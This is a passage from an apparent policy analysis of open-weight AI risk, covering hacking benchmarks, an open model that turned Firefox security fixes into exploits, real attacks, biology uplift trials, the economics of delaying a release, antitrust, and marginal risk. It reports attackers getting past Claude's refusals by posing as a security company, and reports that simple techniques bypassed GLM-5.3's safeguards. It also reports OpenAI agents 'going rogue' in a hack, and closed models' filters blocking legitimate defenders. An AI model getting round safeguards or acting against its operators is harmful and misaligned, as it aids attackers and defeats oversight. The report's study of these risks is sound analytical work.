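From these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the longer test less because it has only a few networks for it. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its set-up to maximise their performance.

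The lag between closed and open models gives security teams with access to the best closed model time to find and fix flaws before an open model catches up. AISI warned that the past lag does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed a jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the same lag as AISI's. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Across all its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6.

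#### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights were released. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had previously reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2, so a gap of a few points on this test is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. The best closed models did much better than Kimi K3. They were able to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never was.

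On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed every step in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

Real networks are usually harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no staff looking for intruders and no security software. An attacker can set off any number of alarms without consequences, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. The test also skips the step of finding a way in, which can be difficult. It resembles a neglected network at a small business much more than a bank's network.

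#### GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but scored below both on ExploitBench. Z.ai launched the model in August and published the weights after a short delay.

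*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete, sophisticated exploits on its own. The analysis found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

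Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had been arguing for stricter rules, so its conclusions need checking against other people's. Its claim about the model's ability matters more than its figures on safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Independent evidence supports at least part of that claim. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of the scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model.

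Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about such scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which made the planted change easier to spot. Such recall, which also occurs in closed models, can make a test exaggerate how well a model would do on software it has never seen.

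| Who measured | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, all cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

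The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's comparison suggests a shorter lag, since Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. But Anthropic said only that both models were strong at building exploits, so GLM-5.3 could still be weaker. Epoch AI and the government institutes use different tests, so the table is not evidence that the lag grew over the summer.

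#### Firefox

Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. Mozilla publishes each repair to the source code of its Firefox browser before it sends the update to users. An attacker can study the repair, work out the flaw, and exploit it while most people still have it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on this task.

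KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. It was first told to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and then it worked without help. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords, as soon as the page loaded. The attack worked on all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

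The Russian summary *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. Each Firefox attack had taken the model 12 to 48 hours and relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark, because the software was real and the flaws weren't planted. But the researchers attacked their own machines, whereas a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files.

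### What an attack costs

At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, and Opus 4.5, the closed model it matched, cost $12.50.

The same low prices let a start-up afford to check contracts or leave a supplier that charges too much. When a hosting company halves the cost of running a model, the model becomes cheaper for every user, including those who want to break into hospital networks. The low prices that the competition case relies on therefore also make attacks cheaper, unless something other than price keeps criminals out.

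But the price of an attempt isn't the price of a successful attack:

average cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an open model costs $46 per attempt and succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones. Each success costs $460 on average. A closed model that costs $85 per attempt and succeeds six times in ten costs about $142 per success. These pairings of cost and success rate are invented, because AISI published the two figures for different models. For a difficult target, a better model can be cheaper overall even at a higher price per attempt, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's price of $1.19 doesn't help a malicious user if the model never succeeds.

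The calculation doesn't include the risk of getting caught. An attacker who uses a closed model may lose the account after a few attempts, but an attacker with a private copy can continue until the money runs out or the target notices. Cheap attempts therefore help most against large numbers of badly defended targets, where a low success rate is enough and nobody is monitoring for failed attempts.

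### Attacks that have actually happened

Documented attacks with open models are far fewer than test results. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malware known as LameHug had reached Ukrainian government offices by email. The malware sent requests to an open Qwen model and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. The team linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

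LameHug shows that a capable attacker found an open model useful, but the model's contribution was modest, since any competent programmer could have written the commands it generated. The attackers also used a copy hosted through Hugging Face rather than running it privately, so Hugging Face could have blocked them if it had noticed.

A second supposed case was a research prototype. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its attack code. Academics at New York University had built it, and nobody had used it on a victim.

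The best-known attack run largely by AI used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a security company. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It couldn't have ended the hackers' access if they had been running a private copy of the model.

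The case is also a reason not to rely on a simple count of attacks. Companies like Anthropic can find and report attacks because they keep records of what customers ask, but nobody keeps such records for privately run copies of open models. Investigators may find malware without learning which model helped write it, so published cases probably understate the use of open models.

The months since GLM-5.3's release have tested the most alarming predictions. In early October, more than a month after its weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence of harm. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have led to more attacks but no disaster. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed later that month, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert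 (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

Neither month is strong evidence of whether open models caused harm. Attackers may need more than a few weeks to build a new model into their operations, so the quiet start wasn't very reassuring. But a disclosure usually means that someone reported a flaw so that it could be fixed, so a rise in disclosures may largely be the work of defenders. To show that open models caused harm, investigators would have to trace particular attacks to them, or find a rise in successful attacks that closed models and ordinary hacking can't explain.

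In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects harm from criminals, who could use released weights to search for unknown software flaws without any company watching and to write tools for moving through a victim's network. They could also fine-tune a model to run long romance and investment scams in fluent local language, with little human supervision. Such scams need no technical breakthrough, so some of the harm could come from models well below the frontier.

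### Biological weapons

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did one of the most thorough studies of a single open model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology, and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.

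The altered gpt-oss answered four sets of questions about biological work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or explaining why an experiment had failed. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three sets and one point better on the fourth. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. Even with extra training, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at correcting procedures, though it answered written questions well.

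A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for concern, called "High", if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisers judged the altered gpt-oss to be below it too. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it altered the model using better training tools than almost any real attacker would have.

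The study tested only written answers, not whether anyone could make anything with them. Also, gpt-oss is more than a year old, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are much more capable in general, so we can't assume OpenAI's conclusion applies to them. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer might even slow an attacker down.

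#### Trials with people

A controlled uplift trial comes closer to measuring what a malicious user gains. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, give both the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare how many succeed. Active Site, a research organisation, ran such a trial in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

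About 5% of the people with AI completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, but too few people succeeded for the difference to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet-only group. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

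Another trial published that month, by Scale AI and SecureBio, took place entirely on computers and found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it. The most likely explanation for the difference between the trials is that models were far better at supplying knowledge than at teaching someone to handle cells and equipment.

Real attackers might have years instead of the weeks the volunteers had, and some would have scientific training. But they would also have to obtain materials and stay hidden, which the volunteers didn't have to do. Both trials used models that are now old. Open models have trailed closed ones by only months, so an attacker today can probably download something better than what the volunteers had. The trials are good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists,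 but they can't show what the models of late 2026 would do.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Closed models blocked Hugging Face's questions about the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents because the details of an attack look much the same whether someone is planning it or responding to it. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, to contain the attack. The essay *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents this as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

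In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the head of a software team describes trouble with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similar to Hugging Face's. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems.

These cases show that strict filters hurt people who need help quickly, but they are weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every capable model. Closed developers could reduce the problem by letting verified security teams through the filters, though a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. GLM-5.2 also did the job despite being well behind the best closed models. The attack came from a closed developer's models, so keeping weights secret would not have prevented it.

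Open models also help people find software flaws before criminals do. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. Z.ai argued that volunteers and small security teams should have such tools, as well as the partners of a few closed developers. But Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview while its weights stayed private. Defenders can therefore benefit greatly without a public release if they are given access.

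The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that wide access favours defenders, who outnumber attackers and have more computing power. Defenders also control the software, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, and Saxe thinks they have less to gain from AI. He expects them to avoid closed models, where a company may be watching, and wants those models widely available for defence.

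Saxe is probably right about large software companies, which can search their own code and repair it quickly. The argument is weaker for everyone who depends on them. Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the repair, and Epoch AI's Firefox test shows how an attacker can exploit the delay. A small hospital with old computers and no security staff gains nothing from a model if nobody there can operate it. The risk of monitoring also evidently didn't deter the group that used Claude in 2025.

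The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations in June 2026 to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools away from attackers. If so, making repairs quickly matters more than it used to, and each month of lag is valuable because it gives defenders more time to make them.

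In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders must detect it and then quickly organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He has more hope that defenders can keep up in cybersecurity if they invest enough. He also worries that AI could give expert skills to people who want to kill but have never had the patience or training to learn how. He suggests that few people until now have had both the motive and the ability.

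This argument is strong once a dangerous pathogen is loose, because a software company can repair a flaw on millions of machines in a few days and there is no equivalent for human bodies. But the attacker has to make the pathogen first, and the attacker's advantage at that stage is less clear. Most of Active Site's volunteers failed at harmless versions of the work, and a supplier that screens its orders may refuse to sell the necessary DNA. Cyberattacks don't have these obstacles, and the evidence that they are a danger is already stronger, even though the worst case in biology would kill far more people.

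## Does it matter that a release cannot be undone?

Both camps accept that nobody can take back published weights. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 concedes that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, and Dario Amodei made a similar point days later in a statement for Anthropic. Supporters of restriction conclude that a developer should wait to publish a model while people are unsure how dangerous it is. They reason that if a model stays closed and start-ups overpay for AI as a result, the developer can publish it the next year or a court can step in, but neither can do anything about the copies if a published model turns out to be dangerous.

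### Where the argument comes from

Environmental economists worked out in 1974 why it matters whether a decision can be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. The planner could delay the road and still build it later, but couldn't get the forests back after felling them. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the averages leave out the chance to learn more and choose differently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, independently reached a similar result.

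Economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible, and waiting brings information. If no information will arrive, delay gains nothing. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that some irreversible projects should go ahead at once, but counted the lost flexibility as one of a project's costs.

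### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has finished a model whose release would bring society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, in which case public copies will cause a harm of 150 in the second period. Everyone will know whether it is dangerous by the start of that period.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
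| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, if recall were possible | 20 | 10 | 19 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test compares releasing now, worth 5, with never releasing, worth 0, so it favors release. Waiting is worth 9, which is the 5 from releasing now, minus the first period's benefit of 10, plus 14 for the 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of 140. By the OECD's definition, the quasi-option value is 4, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best permanent decision made today.

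The last row shows how much the decision depends on irreversibility. If the developer could recall the model, it should release it immediately. A developer can come close to recalling a closed model by switching it off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

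The option to wait changes the decision only for models in a middle range of risk. With the other numbers unchanged, releasing now is better than waiting if the chance of danger is below about 7%, and release fails even the ordinary test if it is above about 13%. Bulte and colleagues' study of Costa Rican forests, which the OECD describes, found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest properly. The same may be true of AI, where estimates of the chance and size of a disaster vary enormously.

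Economists have also applied the argument to AI as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can adopt a new technology that may prove disastrous, and some industries can't switch back. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. When the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should generally spread more slowly, because better capabilities also do more harm when misused. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has a similar incentive, since it won't bear most of the damage from attacks that its model makes possible.

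### If someone else releases an equal model

One developer's patience achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Let q be the probability that this happens in the second period, with the same benefit and the same possible harm. The other release would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average, so:

value of waiting = (1 − q) × 9 + q × (−5) = 9 − 14q

This falls below 5, the value of releasing now, once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

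A rival weakens the case for waiting only if it would publish a dangerous model. If the model is safe, society gets its 10 in the second period whoever publishes it, and if the model is dangerous, a rival that would stop after a bad test result causes no loss. This is one reason Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global and include China.

The value of q also depends on how long a developer waits. The best open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months, so q is probably well above 29% for a wait of a year but could be far lower for a wait of six weeks. The argument therefore supports short delays much better than long ones, as long as people can learn enough during a short delay.

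Delaying a release can be worthwhile even if a rival eventually releases an equivalent model. Suppose defenders use the time to repair their software and halve the harm from the rival's model to 75. The value of waiting is then 9 − 6.5q, and waiting is better if q is below about 62%. Defenders can only reduce the harm this way if they know about the danger and have the staff to act on it.

Withholding a model may not delay everyone equally. Commey (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026) argues that a state agency or a rich criminal group might steal a model, distil it or find a foreign substitute, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer often can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses invented values, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of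 defenders, so withholding the model would still be delaying a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But casual criminals with no other source would gain the full benefit of a release, and their gain could outweigh the advantage to defenders.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate public release, with or without safeguards, was best in about half of them. Giving selected defenders access first and then releasing the model publicly was best in 31%, and permanently controlled access was best in 18%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions the modeller considers plausible. The share for controlled access was 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and 32% with a wider one. The comparison does show that people can believe in irreversible harm without being committed to keeping a model closed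 forever.

### Can lost competition be repaired?

The example also assumes that waiting does no permanent damage to the market. Suppose that while the model is withheld, a few closed suppliers lock in their customers so firmly that competition never recovers, a loss of 4. Waiting is then worth 5, the same as releasing now. A smaller loss also matters when rivals might release. If lock-in causes a loss of 2, releasing now is better than waiting once q exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

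The American government's case against Microsoft shows how long it can take to restore competition. The government sued on 18 May 1998, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011). It accused Microsoft of protecting its Windows monopoly by keeping out middleware, such as web browsers, that might have made customers less dependent on Windows. A trial judge ordered a breakup in 2000. In June 2001 an appeals court found against Microsoft but overturned the breakup order.

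The final judgment of 12 November 2002 left Microsoft as a single company. It protected rival middleware from Microsoft's exclusionary practices and required Microsoft to give other companies technical information so that their products could work with Windows. A committee of technical experts helped enforce it. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011, almost 13 years after the lawsuit began.

The Justice Department's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) declared the remedy a success, saying that nearly every market for desktop middleware had become more competitive and that the judgment had helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to challenge Windows. The department was assessing its own work, and those technologies might have arrived without the judgment. But by 2011 Microsoft no longer dominated computing as it had in 1998, so its power wasn't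 permanent, although Netscape, the browser company at the centre of the case, had disappeared.

The case against Google's search engine has been slower to produce results. The government sued in October 2020. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), the court ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google was a monopolist and issued a six-year final judgment on 5 December 2025. By then, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, the search market had been "frozen in place for over a decade". The court ordered Google to share data and banned exclusive deals for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app.

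However, Google is still allowed to pay phone makers to make its search engine the default. The states that joined the case are appealing against this. They complain that Google can use the proceeds of its past offences to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google has appealed too. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, which would be more than six years after the lawsuit began.

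Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that a second judge refused to break up Google's advertising business in September, despite finding in 2025 that the company had acted illegally. Vaheesan works for an institute that supported the government in both cases, but the refusals are not in dispute.

Governments can do more than this. AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone system, announced on 8 January 1982 that it would break itself up to settle a government antitrust case, and did so on 1 January 1984 (*Breaking the Connection*, American Heritage). American inventors then patented more in telecommunications, and the increase came from companies outside AT&T's old Bell System. But such breakups are extremely rare.

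Supporters of waiting are right that a market can recover, but they can't assume it will recover quickly or completely. Even if the market in the example eventually becomes competitive again, customers don't get back what they overpaid for ten years, and failed companies don't return.

Antitrust law also may not apply. Courts punished Microsoft and Google for excluding rivals unlawfully, but a company that leads because it has the best model, or because regulators told its competitors not to publish theirs, may have broken no law. The simplest remedy would then be to publish the withheld weights. Publishing them would be much faster than a lawsuit, but it would help competition less than an earlier release.

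The rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that the AI market has not been very locked in so far. Holding back one model for a few months would therefore probably not do permanent damage, but a rule that kept every leading model closed for years might.

### Control of AI as a lasting harm

Concentration could have worse effects than high prices. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a tiny number of people could control the AI systems on which the economy, government and military come to depend, with no effective oversight. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this might happen even in an established democracy. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems loyal only to that leader could replace them, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens' cooperation might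 be impossible to remove.

If withholding weights makes such an outcome more likely, both releasing and withholding them risk irreversible harm, and waiting is no longer automatically the cautious choice. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where a country can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions but can't reverse the warming either. In the two-period example, if waiting raised the chance of a lasting harm of 400 by one percentage point, it would add 4 to the expected harm, enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

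It is less clear that publishing weights would prevent a seizure of power. Amodei considers permanent military dominance by an authoritarian government a greater danger than misuse by criminals. But he doesn't think it matters whether that government's models are open, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. His company sells closed models, so some suspicion is reasonable, but he has a point. A citizen with a downloaded model doesn't have a government's chips, weapons or access to official records, and the government can download the model too.

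Public weights would still help somewhat. Outsiders could look for hidden loyalties in a published model, and other companies and institutions would have AI of their own if a supplier tried to cut them off. These are good reasons not to let one company or government keep the best AI to itself indefinitely, but much weaker reasons to publish a particular model today instead of in three months.

### Can people learn without a release?

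Waiting is worth 9 only because the developer learns whether the model is dangerous. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can provide. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If only a release can reveal a model's dangers, the case for some release is stronger.

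*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies the distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions to AI. If adoption is reversible and people learn about harms only through use, society should adopt faster to discover problems sooner. If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who would otherwise have approved the technology should slow down, while one who would have rejected it may want to allow limited use if the results could plausibly change the decision. Limited use is hard to arrange for open weights, because a developer can't control who gets them once they are published.

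Researchers can learn a lot about a model's dangerous capabilities by testing it privately. Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, would have worked just as well on an unpublished model. But they can learn much less from private tests about how many criminals will use a model, or whether defenders will repair their software in time.

A public release isn't a good way to answer those questions either, because private use is hard to observe. A developer can learn more by selling access through an API first, since it can watch how customers use the model and can still withdraw it. The developer will see how customers try to get around the safeguards, though not what they would do without supervision.

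Waiting can be the better choice even if the tests are imperfect. If they miss a share m of dangerous models, and the developer releases everything that passes, waiting is worth 9 − 14m. The formula is the same as for a rival's release because a missed danger does the same damage. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous models. The tests must also let most safe models through. If they blocked half of the safe models, waiting would be worth only 4.5, even if they caught every dangerous one. Amodei says he opposes a ban and wants pre-release tests to settle how risky open models are, but a test that almost no model could pass would amount to a ban.

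### The facts that decide it

The two replies to the asymmetry argument partly conflict, because a critic of waiting can't assume both that rivals are certain to release equal models and that the market will stay closed without this release. If rivals are about to publish equal models, waiting prevents little harm, but customers will soon have alternatives and lock-in will be slight. If nobody else is close, withholding the model may leave its owner with a great deal of power, but it also keeps a dangerous capability out of public hands.

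The most important fact is therefore how long it would take a malicious user to get an equivalent model elsewhere. Commey lists this among six quantities that nobody has measured. Two others are how long defenders need to turn access into working protection and how much harm would come from attackers whose only source is a public release. Benchmark results are only a rough guide to any of the six.

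Delaying a release is easiest to justify when the model is well ahead of every open one, testers can probably detect its danger in weeks, and it would lose little of its commercial value in that time. If the model adds nothing to what people can already download, delay is hardest to justify, because it denies start-ups a supplier while attackers can still use the models already available.

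## Marginal risk: more dangerous than what?

Both camps use the term marginal risk for the danger that a release adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The marginal risk of a new open model depends on what attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private. In an invented example, 100 people attempt the same harmful task. Two would succeed with only a search engine, four with a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail, and seven with the best open model already available. With the new open model, eight would succeed.

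| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Marginal risk | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 6 | What AI adds to older technology |
| Closed model with imperfect safeguards | 4 | 4 | What open weights add to closed models |
| Open models already available | 7 | 1 | What blocking this release would prevent |

An opponent of the release can truthfully say that the model lets six more people succeed, and a supporter that it lets one more succeed. The last row matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a single model, because an attacker who can't get that model will use the next best alternative. A government setting policy for many years should also consider the other rows, since an early enough policy would have covered the older open models too.

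Analysts can easily set the closed-model baseline too low or too high. Closed models carry some risk, because users jailbreak them and customers can sometimes fine-tune away their refusals through an API. But the provider will catch some attackers, so the baseline should not assume that attackers can use everything a closed model is able to do.

Most of the groups that advised NTIA in 2024, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted it to consider marginal risk, but they didn't all propose the same baseline. Meta named older technologies and closed models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, added smaller AI models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to control. Each addition to the baseline can only make a new release look less dangerous.

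### Six steps and a hacking case

The standard method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 researchers borrowed from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their two worked examples was a hacker using an open model to search software for security flaws automatically. In February 2024 they went through it as follows:

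1. **Identify the threat.** The attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a team with a government behind it, and their resources differ greatly.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, since they need only one flaw and defenders have to worry about all of them.
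3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations put defences in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They can run the same search tools on their own software, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded at this with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a request to find flaws is often legitimate and the provider may not be able to tell.
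5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models could extend the reach of fuzzing tools, and Google was already using them to explain what malware does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would need to keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Improvements in the models must not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

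Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but their method gave the opposite result for their other example, fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

The hacking result is now out of date. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that an open model can turn public fixes into working exploits, although the people running it were researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra is closed, so it doesn't provide the evidence missing from the fourth step. But it makes it much harder to assume a stable balance between attack and defence, and an open model of similar ability would need a new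 analysis. Kapoor and colleagues expected to repeat the exercise as models improved.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. In a summary published by Stanford HAI, the researchers call one MIT study a cautionary tale because it didn't compare open models with closed ones or with web search. A study without that comparison can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that the answers make an attack more likely.

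The gap in the evidence doesn't show that the marginal risk was low, either. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Some of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so their "low" rating deserves the same scrutiny. More than two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

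Developers can make this comparison before a release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues emphasized the change in malicious capability more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights. They compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). They had retrained gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could, but they tested the three open rivals without this training. An attacker could have retrained those too, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much malicious capability gpt-oss would add.

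### How NTIA used marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- Future open models would add it to the risk from those already released.

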